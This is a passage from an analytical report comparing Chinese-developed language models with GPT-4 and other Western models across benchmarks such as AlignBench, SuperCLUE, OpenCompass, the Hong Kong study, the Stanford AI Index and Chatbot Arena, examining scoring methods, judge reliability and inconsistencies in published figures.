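| Writing | 75 | 8.67 | 7.93 | 7.03 | ChatGLM-Turbo, 7.77 | 0.90 |
| Role-playing | 116 | 8.47 | 7.51 | 7.28 | ChatGLM-Turbo, 7.76 | 0.71 |
| Advice and other open questions | 38 | 8.61 | 7.42 | 7.29 | ChatGLM-Turbo, 8.16 | 0.45 |
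| Chinese language and culture | 58 | 7.33 | 6.93 | 5.81 | ERNIE 3.5, 7.60 | −0.27 |

Picking the best Chinese-developed model in each category, instead of using one model throughout, makes less difference here than on SuperCLUE. ChatGLM-Turbo alone trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 3.06 points in mathematics and 2.40 in logic, but by at most 1.41 in any other category. The choice of GPT-4 version makes more difference. The best Chinese-developed models beat the June version in open questions, role-playing, and Chinese language and culture, but beat GPT-4 Turbo only in Chinese language and culture.

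The overall gap also depends on how the categories are weighted. AlignBench averages mathematics and logic into one score, averages the other six categories into another, and takes the mean of the two. Mathematics and logic therefore count for half of the total, although they contain only 30% of the questions. GPT-4 Turbo led ChatGLM-Turbo by 1.77 points under this weighting, but would lead by 1.28 if all eight categories counted equally.

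Two features of the design could have exaggerated GPT-4's lead. GPT-4 judged the models' answers against reference answers it had drafted itself, though annotators corrected the drafts and searched the web for evidence on questions that required knowledge. The team also made the test harder by discarding the half of the candidate questions on which GPT-3.5, ChatGLM and SparkDesk did best. This filtering can't explain the whole pattern, because ERNIE 3.5 took no part in it and also trailed GPT-4 by far more in mathematics and logic than in other kinds of task.

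Most of the team belonged to Zhipu AI or Tsinghua University, which developed ChatGLM. Their affiliation is a reason to be cautious about ChatGLM-Turbo's narrow lead over ERNIE 3.5 in the overall score, but it gives little reason to doubt the large deficit in mathematics, because that result reflected badly on their own model.

To check GPT-4's grading, Liu and colleagues had people grade eight models' answers to 400 questions. When neither rated two answers as tied, GPT-4 and the human graders preferred the same one in 79% of cases for logic and 77% for mathematics, but only 70% for writing and 68% for open questions. The large gaps in reasoning are therefore better supported than the small ones in writing and advice, which a more accurate judge might have found to be larger or smaller.

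### OpenCompass 2.0 and SuperBench

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's OpenCompass 2.0 results, published on 30 January 2024, covered the next generation of Chinese-developed models. In *China-Developed Large AI Models Are Still Weak in Complex Reasoning*, written for the news service Yicai, Liu (2024) reported that GPT-4 Turbo came first with only 61.8 out of 100 points, just ahead of Zhipu's GLM-4, Alibaba's Qwen-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0. Chen Kai, a scientist at the laboratory, warned against reading the small gap as equal ability. The Chinese-developed models were close to GPT-4 Turbo in knowledge and language, especially Chinese, but still had a long way to go in reasoning.

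The laboratory found a similar strength in language when it tested its own models, called InternLM. According to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024), their win rate on a set of 520 questions rivaled GPT-4 Turbo's in Chinese language and creative tasks. GPT-4 Turbo judged each pair of answers in both orders.

If a model trails by 5 points in one category of task and 15 in another, some of the difference may come from how each category is scored. The August 2024 version of CompassBench, for example, scored knowledge and mathematics against fixed answers but had judges assess language and reasoning, according to OpenCompass' *CompassBench 介绍*.

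Tsinghua University and the state-backed Zhongguancun Laboratory compared 14 models in March 2024 using their SuperBench benchmark. As Le reports in *Baidu and Zhipu AI’s large language models top Chinese generative AI rankings*, foreign models such as GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 led in most capabilities, while Chinese models did better on Chinese-language tasks. The researchers found "obvious gaps" in writing code and in acting in real-world environments, where a model has to carry out operations instead of only describing them.

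ERNIE 4.0 was an exception to the weakness in mathematics. It tied with Claude 3 for first place in that category of SuperBench, while GPT-4 models came fourth and fifth, according to *清华大模型报告:文心一言4.0整体表现亮眼* (2024), an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu. Most other models scored around 55, clearly behind the leaders. ERNIE 4.0 also led in reading comprehension, Chinese understanding and safety. The article praises Baidu throughout and selects categories in which its model did well, so it is a poor guide to ERNIE 4.0's overall standing, but the individual rankings are specific enough to take seriously. Baidu may therefore have closed the gap in mathematics before other Chinese companies did.

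### What the tests agree on

The most consistent result was on tasks that tested Chinese language ability, where Chinese-developed models came close to GPT-4 or beat it on AlignBench, OpenCompass 2.0 and SuperBench. SuperCLUE has no matching category, but GPT-4's weakest category there was semantic understanding. The gap was also relatively small in conversation and role-playing on both SuperCLUE and AlignBench.

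SuperCLUE and SuperBench both show a large gap in coding, and later results are consistent with this. In 2024, SenseTime's SenseChat V5 overtook a version of GPT-4 Turbo in SuperCLUE's total score, with 80.03 points to 79.13, but was clearly behind in programming, according to *中國評測機構宣稱中國大模型已正式超越 GPT-4 Turbo,中文表現更好*. The gap also depends on how difficult the programs are. In Zeng and colleagues' report on their own models, the May 2024 version of GLM-4 solved 78.5% of the problems in HumanEval, which are mostly introductory exercises, compared with 67.0% for the original GPT-4. On NaturalCodeBench, which draws on requests from real users, GLM-4 solved 47.1% and GPT-4's June 2023 version solved 52.8%. Zeng and colleagues trust HumanEval less because its problems have appeared in training data.

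The gap in reasoning and mathematics was large on AlignBench, OpenCompass 2.0 and C-Eval Hard, and for most models on SuperBench. On SuperCLUE, it was large for MiniMax but not for ERNIE Bot. A January 2024 test at the University of Hong Kong, by 蒋 and colleagues, showed a different pattern across its sub-tasks.

These tests are only partly independent of one another. AlignBench and SuperBench both come from Tsinghua, and GPT-4 was the judge for both SuperCLUE and AlignBench. If GPT-4 was too lenient toward fluent but mediocre prose, both SuperCLUE and AlignBench would have understated the gap in writing.

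The gap in reasoning also narrowed quickly. On a revised version of AlignBench, the January 2024 version of GLM-4 trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 0.65 points in mathematics and 0.46 in logic, and led it by 0.97 in Chinese language and culture. Zeng and colleagues reported these scores for their own model, on a test their institutions had made, and the revision changed the reference answers. Even with a generous allowance for these problems, GLM-4 was a large improvement on ChatGLM-Turbo, which had been about 3 points behind in mathematics two months earlier.

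Chinese-developed models still trailed well behind on the hardest problems in 2025. On Olympiad problems, HKU Business School scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 48 points and the best Chinese-developed models at 28. The gap was much smaller on reasoning questions that combine text with pictures, where GPT-5 scored 91 and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro scored 85, according to HKU Business School's *Evaluation of Multimodal Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Chinese Contexts*.

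### Why reasoning and code lagged

Part of the pattern may not have been specific to Chinese models. On AlignBench, GPT-3.5 trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 2.12 points in mathematics and 2.64 in logic, but by 1.19 to 1.88 in the other categories. ChatGLM-Turbo and ERNIE 3.5 had much the same weakness, although ERNIE 3.5 scored slightly higher than GPT-3.5 in logic and lower in mathematics. GPT-4 seems to have improved most over earlier models in reasoning, so any developer still at the level of GPT-3.5 would have trailed most there.

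Research by the ChatGLM team may explain why a model that is somewhat weaker overall can fall so far behind in reasoning. The team found that models with the same loss, meaning that they predict text equally well, tend to do equally well on other tasks, whatever their size. On some tasks, including grade-school mathematics, models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain threshold. A model whose loss is just above the threshold could therefore write fluent Chinese and still fail at arithmetic. This fits MiniMax's results well, but nobody outside the company could check whether it explains them, because MiniMax did not publish its model's loss.

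The small size of many Chinese-developed models is a more obvious explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. AlignBench includes three families of models in two sizes each. Qwen's score for mathematics and logic rose by 1.08 points from 7 to 14 billion parameters, twice the rise in its language score. Baichuan2 and InternLM improved more in language than in reasoning. Size may have mattered, but increasing it did not consistently help reasoning more than language.

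Training can also greatly improve a small model's mathematics without increasing its size. The three ChatGLM models with about 6 billion parameters scored 1.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems in March 2023, 25.9% in June and 72.3% in October, though the October score was for the base model. Zeng and colleagues credit the June gains to more high-quality data, and the October gains to more diverse data, longer training and better methods. However, AlignBench's mathematics score rose only from 3.16 to 3.55 between the second and third chat versions. AlignBench includes advanced mathematics, so progress on grade-school problems like GSM8K's may not raise its score. The third version also showed signs of having practised on GSM8K's own training problems, which probably accounts for some of the difference.

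The amount of code in the training data seems to have mattered for performance on programming tasks. Zhipu's team trained its second programming model, CodeGeeX2-6B, on an additional 600 billion tokens of code. It had less than half as many parameters as the first CodeGeeX but solved 54% to 83% more problems on the first attempt in Python, C++, Java, JavaScript and Go. It was also built on a newer language model, so the extra code may not explain all of the improvement.

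Language is a weak explanation for the gap in code, since GLM-4 trailed GPT-4's June 2023 version on NaturalCodeBench by about 6 points when the requests were in English and 5 when they were in Chinese. Language better explains the areas in which Chinese-developed models did well. AlignBench suggests that these models had more training examples about Chinese culture, written to teach them how to answer users. CharacterBox likewise attributes the strength of Qwen2.5 and Baichuan2 in Chinese scenes to large amounts of Chinese training text.

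Demand could also have played a part. Lin Dahua of the Shanghai AI Laboratory told Yicai that many Chinese chatbots were used only for casual conversation and customer service, where talking nonsense did little harm, whereas an error in a company's financial analysis would be serious. Developers of those chatbots had less reason to work on mathematics than on a pleasant style. But weak mathematics could also have limited demand, since businesses would not have used a model for financial analysis if it could not calculate reliably.

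Low mathematics scores were not limited to Chinese-developed models either. In June 2024, the laboratory gave China's college entrance exam to OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from the French company Mistral and several Chinese-developed models. All seven did fairly well in Chinese and English but failed mathematics, as Liu (2024) reports in *Chat GPT-4o, Six Other AI Chatbots Flunk China’s College Entrance Math Test*.

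## Human votes and human ratings

GPT-4 judged the open-ended answers on SuperCLUE and AlignBench, but other projects used human judges. Some let users vote for the better of two answers, and others had raters grade each answer on a scale. MiniMax matched Claude-instant in votes by Chinese users, but those users never voted on GPT-4. In a January 2024 study from the University of Hong Kong, Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 came first, just ahead of GPT-4 Turbo, mainly because of its scores on exam questions with an answer key.

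### The LangYa votes

Xu and colleagues collected about 9,900 votes through LangYa, SuperCLUE's voting website, starting on 15 May 2023. The table compares each model's win-and-tie rate against the other models in these votes with its rate against ChatGPT as judged by GPT-4, both in percent.

| Model | Users' votes | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | 86.69 | 57.94 |
| Claude-instant | 86.00 | 69.51 |
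| ChatGLM2-6B | 85.63 | 36.50 |
| ChatGLM-130B | 82.76 | 42.46 |
| RWKV-world-7B | 80.15 | 12.45 |
| Ziya-13B | 72.48 | 22.04 |
| MOSS | 69.01 | 21.14 |

MiniMax's lead over Claude-instant could be due to chance. If the votes were spread evenly, each model took part in about 2,800 contests, and chance could shift the difference by almost 2 points either way. Still, Chinese users liked MiniMax about as much as Claude-instant, whereas in GPT-4's ratings it was 12 points behind.

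The votes by category show similar strengths to GPT-4's judgments. Claude-instant led MiniMax by 32 points in code and 21 in calculation, while MiniMax led by 5 to 7 points in small talk, knowledge and role-playing. Logic was an exception, as GPT-4 judged MiniMax weak there but MiniMax won or tied 95% of the users' votes, though this could mean as few as 21 out of 22 votes.

The rates are high because a tie counts in favor of both models. The seven rates average 80.4%, which implies that about 61% of the contests were ties, assuming each model took part equally often and no other models were in the pool. Most votes would then not show which answer was better, which helps explain why ChatGLM2-6B was only 1 point behind MiniMax in the votes but 21 points behind with GPT-4 as judge. ChatGLM2-6B also probably received few votes, since it came out six weeks after the voting began and its rates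 are 100% in three categories and 0% in role-playing.

### RWKV's two scores

RWKV-world-7B won or tied 80% of its contests on LangYa but 12% of those that GPT-4 judged. Part of the difference comes from the opponents, since most models in the LangYa pool were weaker than ChatGPT. MOSS's rate was also higher on LangYa, at 69% compared with 21%. But RWKV's rate increased far more than those of MOSS and Ziya, and it ranked above both on LangYa.

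RWKV's published overall rate in the users' votes is more likely to be an error than a sign that users liked something about its answers that GPT-4 didn't score highly. The overall rate is higher than RWKV's rate in any of the ten categories, which range from 24% to 65%. That cannot be right, because an overall rate is a weighted average of the category rates. For each of the other six models, the overall rate is within the range of its category rates.

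RWKV's rates in the ten categories average 43%. Votes outside the categories could in theory raise its overall rate to 80%, because Xu and colleagues claim only that the majority of questions fit the categories. But about two thirds of RWKV's votes would have to lie outside them, and it would have to have won or tied every one. If its true rate was near 43%, RWKV was last in the users' votes too.

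### Which test predicts the votes?

Xu and colleagues also used the votes to find which of their tests best predicted what users liked. They calculated Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. The correlation with the votes was 0.795 for the closed-ended questions, 0.875 for the first open-ended questions and 0.899 for the follow-ups. A combination of 49% closed-ended score and 51% follow-up score reached 0.940.

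Recalculating the correlations from the published scores gives the same numbers only without Claude-instant and RWKV, so the reported correlations are based on five models: MiniMax, the two ChatGLM models, Ziya and MOSS. The next table shows how the correlations change when Claude-instant and RWKV are included, first with RWKV's published rate and then with the average of its category rates.

| Test | Five models | All seven | All seven, with RWKV at 43% |
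|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-ended questions | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.96 |
| First open-ended questions | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Follow-ups | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The closed-ended test is either the worst or the best of the three predictors, depending on one doubtful number. The estimates are also imprecise because they rest on only five models. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.3 to 0.99 for the closed-ended questions and from 0.08 to 0.99 for the follow-ups. The result for the mixture is weaker than it looks, because Xu and colleagues chose the weights that best fit these same five models, and a mixture chosen that way can never do worse than the follow-ups alone.

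Ziya and MOSS did worst of the five models both on the open-ended tests and in the users' votes. But the correlations are not enough to show whether follow-up questions predict users' preferences better than single questions. They also can't confirm the size of GPT-4's lead, since users never voted on GPT-4, ERNIE Bot or SparkDesk.

### Chatbot Arena

LangYa followed the example of Chatbot Arena, a voting website that Xu and colleagues describe as designed for English users. The Arena's first ranking, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covers votes from 24 April to 1 May 2023. Vicuna-13B came first with an Elo rating of 1169, and ChatGLM-6B came fifth with 985. These ratings imply an expected score for ChatGLM-6B of about 26% against Vicuna-13B and about 47% against Alpaca-13B, a Stanford model rated 1008.

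ChatGLM-6B had less than half as many parameters as either of these two models, and the ranking did not yet include GPT-4. The ranking therefore compared small downloadable models rather than the best on each side. The language of the prompts probably mattered too. ChatGLM easily beat Vicuna-13B in a Chinese-language test a few weeks later, although the ChatGLM model tested there may have been Zhipu's larger one.

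### Xinhua Institute's test

Xinhua Institute's report of June 2023 describes a test in which a team of experts graded eight models' answers to 300 questions between 22 and 26 May. An answer that was usable immediately earned 5 points, one that needed some editing earned 3, and an irrelevant or incoherent one earned 1. The maximum total was 1,500.

| Part | Questions | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | ERNIE Bot | Tongyi Qianwen |
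|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic abilities | 100 | 420 | 397 | 363 | 347 |
| "IQ" (knowledge and logic) | 100 | 395 | 355 | 378 | 334 |
| "EQ" (dealing with people) | 50 | 228 | 215 | 187 | 177 |
| Help with work | 50 | 213 | 196 | 184 | 162 |
| Published total | 300 | 1,246 | 1,148 | 1,112 | 1,020 |

SparkDesk followed with 1,010 points, SenseTime's SenseChat with 967, ChatGLM with 943 and Vicuna-13B with 801. ChatGLM tied with ERNIE Bot in help with work, although Chen reported in *Chinese tech giant Baidu's Ernie Bot tops the ranking of Chinese AI* that ERNIE Bot did best among the Chinese models in all four parts.

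ERNIE Bot trailed GPT-4 by 0.45 points per question and GPT-3.5 by only 0.12. It came closest to GPT-4 in the "IQ" part. This agrees with SuperCLUE, where its smallest deficit was in logic. The gap was widest on questions about emotions and relationships, at 0.82 points per question. The basic abilities tested included creating pictures, which ERNIE Bot could do but OpenAI's chatbots at the time could not, so the gap in language alone may have been larger.

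The totals for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 don't match the sums of their parts, which are 1,256 and 1,163. Elsewhere in the report, their "IQ" scores are 15 points lower, at 380 and 340. Using the lower scores makes GPT-3.5's total correct but leaves GPT-4's off by 5 points. The ranking is the same with either set of scores, but the lower ones shrink GPT-4's "IQ" lead over ERNIE Bot from 17 points to 2.

One task was to write fewer than 100 characters about alcohol without using the Chinese character for it. GPT-4 did this by describing a golden liquid and its warmth. GPT-3.5, ERNIE Bot and the other four Chinese-developed models all used the forbidden character, and Vicuna answered in English. A person sees such failures at once, but a formula that compares wording with a reference answer might miss them.

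The Xinhua Institute acknowledged that its results were partly subjective. Its published rules don't include the number of experts or whether they knew which model wrote each answer. If they did, national pride or a model's reputation could have raised or lowered the grades.

### The Hong Kong study in Chinese

The University of Hong Kong's study from January 2024 is larger and better documented. 蒋 and colleagues used APIs to test 14 models from late 2023 on more than 1,700 questions in Chinese. Over 1,300 questions were closed-ended, over 200 were open-ended, and about 200 tested safety. Many of the open-ended questions came from ordinary users, and the team corrected only the typing errors in them.

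At least three people rated each open-ended answer on a scale from 1 to 7. All had at least a master's degree and knew language models well. They used different criteria for each kind of task, such as accuracy and fluency for translations. The team then converted the ratings to a scale up to 100, so 5.6 out of 7 became 80. The table gives the results for general language ability. Of the tasks in the table, only logic and reasoning had an answer key, so its scores are percentages of correct answers.

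| Task | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (June) | GPT-3.5 | ERNIE 4.0 | Qwen-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free questions | 94.29 | 82.90 | 81.43 | 79.64 | 76.96 |
| Writing | 74.50 | 70.06 | 67.77 | 71.15 | 66.03 |
| Translation | 78.31 | 79.76 | 72.32 | 77.98 | 76.34 |
| Summaries | 75.34 | 77.55 | 61.05 | 84.44 | 74.06 |
| Conversation over several turns | 95.71 | 96.07 | 92.14 | 98.93 | 92.50 |
| Following instructions | 89.52 | 84.29 | 77.50 | 84.29 | 80.00 |
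| Logic and reasoning | 80.00 | 76.25 | 48.75 | 80.00 | 71.25 |
| Acting out a situation | 80.64 | 77.93 | 77.50 | 70.43 | 72.43 |
| Role-playing | 75.00 | 80.60 | 78.21 | 73.45 | 67.44 |
| Average | 82.59 | 80.60 | 72.96 | 80.03 | 75.22 |

This pattern is almost the reverse of AlignBench's. ERNIE 4.0 was level with GPT-4 Turbo in reasoning, but all three OpenAI models beat every Chinese-developed model in role-playing and in acting out situations. GPT-4 Turbo's largest lead over ERNIE 4.0 was 15 points, in answers to free questions.

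The reasoning questions were fairly easy. Half were mathematics problems, mostly modelled on GSM8K with new numbers. There were only 80 questions, so chance could shift the difference by about 12 points. But ERNIE 4.0 also roughly matched the GPT-4 models on about 100 college mathematics questions, scoring 45.5%, compared with 44.6% for GPT-4 Turbo and 46.5% for GPT-4. Baidu's improvements since ERNIE 3.5, the version tested on AlignBench, probably explain most of the change. Few other Chinese companies had caught up. MiniMax scored 55% in reasoning and Baichuan2-13B only 16%.

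The role-playing result is harder to reconcile with earlier tests. ChatGLM-Turbo had beaten both GPT-3.5 and the same June version of GPT-4 on AlignBench, where GPT-4 was the judge. In the Hong Kong test, the criteria for acting out a situation included how human an answer seemed and whether its emotional tone was appropriate. People may judge these qualities differently from GPT-4, but the two tests also used different models and prompts.

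iFlytek's founder, Liu Qingfeng, had promised in May 2023 that SparkDesk would catch up with ChatGPT by the end of October, according to the South China Morning Post. In the Hong Kong study, version 3.0 of SparkDesk scored 72.61 in general language ability, practically the same as GPT-3.5. In Chinese, at least, the promise was roughly fulfilled if "ChatGPT" meant the free version.

### School subjects, safety and the total

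Two Chinese-developed models did best on exam questions. Qwen-Max answered 77.2% correctly and ERNIE 4.0 73.1%, ahead of GPT-4 Turbo (67.8%), SparkDesk (66.7%) and GPT-4 (65.8%). These figures average the results for secondary-school and college subjects. Qwen-Max led GPT-4 Turbo by 14 points at secondary level but by less than 5 at college level.

The source of the questions may account for some of this difference. Most of the secondary-school questions came from the 2023 entrance exams for senior high school. 蒋 and colleagues chose them because models were less likely to have seen such recent questions, but Baidu did not release ERNIE 4.0 until October 2023, so it could have trained on them. Many of the college questions came from unpublished exams at universities in China, Hong Kong and Singapore. Contamination could explain why the Chinese-developed models had a smaller lead on the college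 questions, but the secondary-school questions also included more about China, especially in history and geography, which could explain it too.

GPT-3.5's exam results are not a credible measure of its knowledge. It scored 25.7% on the secondary-school questions, including 17% in history and geography, which is below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. It had scored above 50% on C-Eval, so it probably failed to answer in the required format. Its overall rank of tenth is therefore weak evidence of how far Chinese-developed models had passed it.

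For safety, raters graded whether a model recognized a harmful request and whether it gave constructive advice. ERNIE 4.0 came first with 68.25, just ahead of GPT-4 Turbo with 67.25, while the June version of GPT-4 came tenth with 59.00. In a later report, 蒋 and colleagues observed that the older GPT models often refused dangerous requests in a single sentence when used through the API. Such refusals earn few points for advice, even though they are safe.

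蒋 and colleagues weighted language at 40.56%, school subjects at 32.22% and safety at 27.22%, after asking nine professionals how important each was. ERNIE 4.0 finished first with 74.58, followed by GPT-4 Turbo with 73.66 and Qwen-Max with 72.97. In the weighted total, ERNIE gained 1.7 points over GPT-4 Turbo on school subjects and 0.3 on safety, but lost 1.0 on language. The team placed all three models in the same top group because such small differences might not be statistically significant. The test left out programming, where SuperCLUE had found a particularly large gap.

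### Testing the judges

The Hong Kong team also wanted a model to judge the answers in pairs, since people could hardly read all of the roughly 19,000 pairs. It tested GPT-4 Turbo without extra training, ERNIE 4.0 with extra training, and GPT-3.5 trained further on human preferences from Chatbot Arena and the team's own Chinese data. GPT-4 Turbo and ERNIE 4.0 each agreed with the human preferences less than 45% of the time. GPT-3.5 agreed more than 65% of the time, so the team used it.

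This result undermines SuperCLUE and AlignBench less than it appears to, because the team derived the "human preferences" from ratings of single answers rather than from votes on pairs. Whichever answer had the higher average rating counted as the winner, however small the difference. Exact ties were therefore rare, and tossing a coin would have produced about 50% agreement. GPT-4 Turbo did worse than that, probably because it marked many pairs as ties or gave verdicts that the team could not use. Zheng and colleagues had found much higher agreement in English, using real human comparisons. The trial is a reason for caution about untuned judges in Chinese, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 Turbo picked the wrong answers.

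The retrained judge's rankings also differed from the human ratings. Across free questions, writing, situations and role-playing, it ranked GPT-3.5 second with an Elo rating of 1197, well above GPT-4 with 1048, whereas the human raters had put GPT-4 slightly ahead. 蒋 and colleagues suspect that the judge still favored answers like its own. The judge also ranked ChatGLM3-6B fourth, above GPT-4, although the raters had graded that model much lower. The team thinks the raters penalized ChatGLM3-6B more than the judge did for sometimes mixing English words into its Chinese answers.

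The model judge and the human raters both ranked GPT-4 Turbo first on these four tasks, but its lead looks much larger in the judge's ratings. Those put it 351 Elo points ahead of ERNIE 4.0, which predicts that it would win about 88% of contests between the two. The raters gave GPT-4 Turbo an average score of 81.1 and ERNIE 4.0 an average of 73.7, a difference of about half a point on the original seven-point scale.

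### The same comparison in English

In February 2024, 蒋 and colleagues published a similar test in English, with about 1,200 new questions and 16 models, nine of them from Chinese developers. The 12 raters all had doctorates in relevant fields and a native-level command of English. At least three raters graded each language answer, and at least two graded each safety answer. The total score used the same weights as the Chinese test.

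GPT-4 Turbo came first and was the only model with a total above 80. Google's Gemini Pro, Meta's Llama 2 70B, GPT-4, ERNIE 4.0 and Claude 2 followed in that order, all scoring between 73 and 78 and ahead of GPT-3.5. SenseTime's model and Qwen-Max were close to GPT-3.5, with scores of 67 to 70. SparkDesk was in the next group down, so it had not caught up with GPT-3.5 in English.

Switching from Chinese to English changed the results most on exam questions. In Chinese, ERNIE 4.0 led GPT-4 Turbo by 5 points and Qwen-Max led it by 9. In English, GPT-4 Turbo got about 76% right, ERNIE 4.0 between 60% and 70%, and Qwen-Max between 50% and 60%, so ERNIE 4.0 trailed by at least 6 points and Qwen-Max by at least 16. The exam content also changed, since many of the English questions came from American schools and universities. The two tests therefore cannot separate a model's command of English from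 its knowledge of what Western students learn.

HKU Business School (2024) attributes the Chinese-developed models' weaker English results to their mostly Chinese training data. 蒋 and colleagues found that these models generally understood the questions but sometimes answered in the wrong language. SenseTime's model occasionally inserted Chinese words, and MiniMax gave some answers entirely in Chinese.

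In role-playing and acting out situations, however, ERNIE 4.0 came third in the combined ranking, ahead of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which had both beaten it in Chinese. The team noticed that the GPT models often pointed out that they were AI systems without feelings or experiences, which lowered their scores for staying in character. A developer could change that behavior without changing the model's capability.

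## The 2023 gap over time, in points and in months

Chinese developers took about 14 months to match the original GPT-4, according to the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index. GPT-4's score on that index is uncertain, so the figure could plausibly be between about 8 and 21 months. SuperCLUE, the Stanford AI Index and Chatbot Arena also show the gap shrinking, but it is hard to tell by how much because their questions, scoring or selection of models changed between dates.

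### SuperCLUE's later rounds

SuperCLUE's makers kept testing new models after July 2023, so their results look like a ready-made series.

| Round | Questions | Scoring | Lead over the best Chinese-developed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Multiple choice | Answer key | GPT-4, 23 points |
| July 2023, closed-ended | 300, multiple choice | Answer key | GPT-4, 10 points |
| July 2023, open-ended | 300, each with a follow-up | GPT-4 compares each answer with ChatGPT's | GPT-4, 37 points |
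| April 2024 | 2,194, on tasks from coding to safety | Four model judges, including GPT-4 Turbo, grade answers from 1 to 5 | GPT-4 Turbo, more than 4 points |

In April 2024 the Chinese-developed models closest to the leading Western ones were Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 and Baichuan AI's Baichuan3. ChinAI still called the gap significant, even for questions and answers in Chinese.

The fall from 37 points to just over 4 does not mean that almost nine tenths of the gap disappeared in nine months, because grades show how narrow a defeat was and pairwise comparisons do not. Suppose all four judges give every answer from one model a 4, while three of them give every answer from its rival a 4 and the fourth gives each a 3. The averages are 4.0 and 3.75, a gap of 5 points on a scale of 100, yet the first model could win every direct comparison of the same answers.

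The models tested also changed. GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4 at the top, and neither ERNIE 4.0 nor Baichuan3 existed in July 2023. The April round therefore measures the distance to a newer frontier model, which is the right comparison for April 2024 but gives little information about how far Chinese developers had come relative to the GPT-4 of 2023.

To check the April grades, SuperCLUE's makers had people review the four judges' grades on 100 questions and found them 93.8% reliable on average. They also compared the scores with Chatbot Arena's ratings and found a very high correlation. These checks support the broad ranking of the 32 models but are too coarse to confirm a 4-point lead. In another round in 2024, SenseTime's SenseChat V5 scored slightly higher than a version of GPT-4 Turbo.

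In late 2023, GPT-4 led Kimi, a chatbot from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, by 17 points on SuperCLUE's leaderboard, according to *GPT-4 vs China’s Top LLM* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. That is an upper limit on the gap, since another Chinese-developed model may have scored higher than Kimi. ChinaTalk's editors had picked Kimi as their favorite Chinese chatbot and then compared it with GPT-4 on office tasks.

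They found little difference between GPT-4 and Kimi in brainstorming, summarizing, Chinese writing and searching the web. GPT-4 was clearly better at editing English, where it cut a hospital's introduction to about half its length. It also wrote the better Chinese poem, but it ended a Chinese business email with a literal translation of an English closing. Kimi refused all four questions about Taiwan's politics, which GPT-4 answered in detail.

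The editors concluded that the gap for a typical office worker was "not that large" and doubted claims that Chinese models were years behind, though they called their method far from rigorous. A gap tends not to show on easy tasks, because two models that can both write a usable email will look equal even if one is much better at harder work. The 17-point gap and the editors' impression can therefore both be right.

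### The Stanford AI Index

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) surveys the field every year. Its *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) compares the best American and Chinese scores on four tests, in percentage points.

| Test | Content | Gap at the end of 2023 | Gap at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 17.5 | 0.3 |
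| MMMU | Expert-level questions with text and pictures | 13.5 | 8.1 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 24.3 | 1.6 |
| HumanEval | Short programming exercises | 31.6 | 3.7 |

The chart behind these figures labels scores by country, not by model, but other parts of the chapter allow a partial reconstruction. Google's Gemini scored 59.4% on MMMU at the end of 2023, so if it was the American leader, the best Chinese-developed model in the data scored 45.9%. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, so if it was the American leader on that benchmark, the best Chinese-developed model scored 68.9%.

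That MMLU score is too low. In November 2023, Alibaba reported 77.4% for Qwen-72B and 01.AI reported 76.3% for Yi-34B, so the gap to GPT-4 was 9 or 10 points by the developers' own figures. In December, Google reported about 90% for Gemini Ultra, but Google used a form of chain-of-thought prompting that other developers did not. Even by that score, the gap to Qwen-72B was less than 13 points.

Another figure in the chapter suggests that Qwen-72B and Yi-34B, both open-weight (downloadable) models, are missing from the MMLU data. Stanford HAI puts the lead of closed models over open-weight ones at 15.9 points in late 2023. If the data had included Qwen-72B's reported score, that lead could not have exceeded 13 points. The researchers may have lacked the two Chinese models' scores or used lower ones from another source.

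Developers tend to report scores that are too high. Stanford HAI generally takes their scores at face value but warns that on MMLU they can differ by as much as five points from what academic researchers later measure. An analysis by SPAR (2026) of 194 pairs of scores found that laboratories' own results were on average 5.0 points higher than independent ones, with no statistically significant difference in this excess between American and Chinese laboratories. If both sides overstate their scores by about the same amount, the gap is mostly unaffected. It would reach 17.5 points only if Qwen-72B's score were cut by five points and Gemini Ultra's were left unchanged. A gap of 9 to 13 points on MMLU is a better estimate for the end of 2023, although contamination could have inflated the scores on either side.

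The figures for the end of 2024 have a different weakness. A gap of 0.3 points on MMLU mainly shows that the best models on both sides had little room left to improve on the test. By then OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 92.3% on MMLU, only 5.9 points more than GPT-4 had scored 18 months earlier, and its successor o1 had scored 94.8% on MATH.

MMMU is more informative because its top scores were still well below 100%. If o1, with 78.2%, was the leading American model at the end of 2024, the best Chinese-developed model scored 70.1%. In that case, the top Chinese score had risen about 24 points in a year and the top American score about 19. The gap narrowed on this test too, but much less than on the other three.

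*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that it is a mistake to measure all past models with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is a product of its era. A test from 2020 could separate the models of 2023 fairly well but hardly separate those of late 2024.

### Arena ratings

Chatbot Arena rates models by having people vote between their answers, so its ratings are not capped the way scores against an answer key are. Stanford HAI reports that the top American model's rating was 9.26% higher than the top Chinese model's in January 2024 and 1.70% higher in February 2025.

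For ratings of this kind, however, only differences in points are meaningful, not percentages. In February 2025 the American model was rated 1,385 and the Chinese model 1,362. With a 23-point lead, the American model would be expected to win about 53% of their contests.

The following year's edition, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), extends the series back to May 2023. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-4 then had a rating of 1,322, while the top Chinese-developed model had fewer than 1,000 points. With a gap of more than 322 points, GPT-4 would be expected to win at least 86% of contests between the two.

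The Chinese-developed model was the small ChatGLM-6B, so the gap between the best models on each side was smaller than in this comparison. The gap on Arena later narrowed partly because the site added larger Chinese-developed models.

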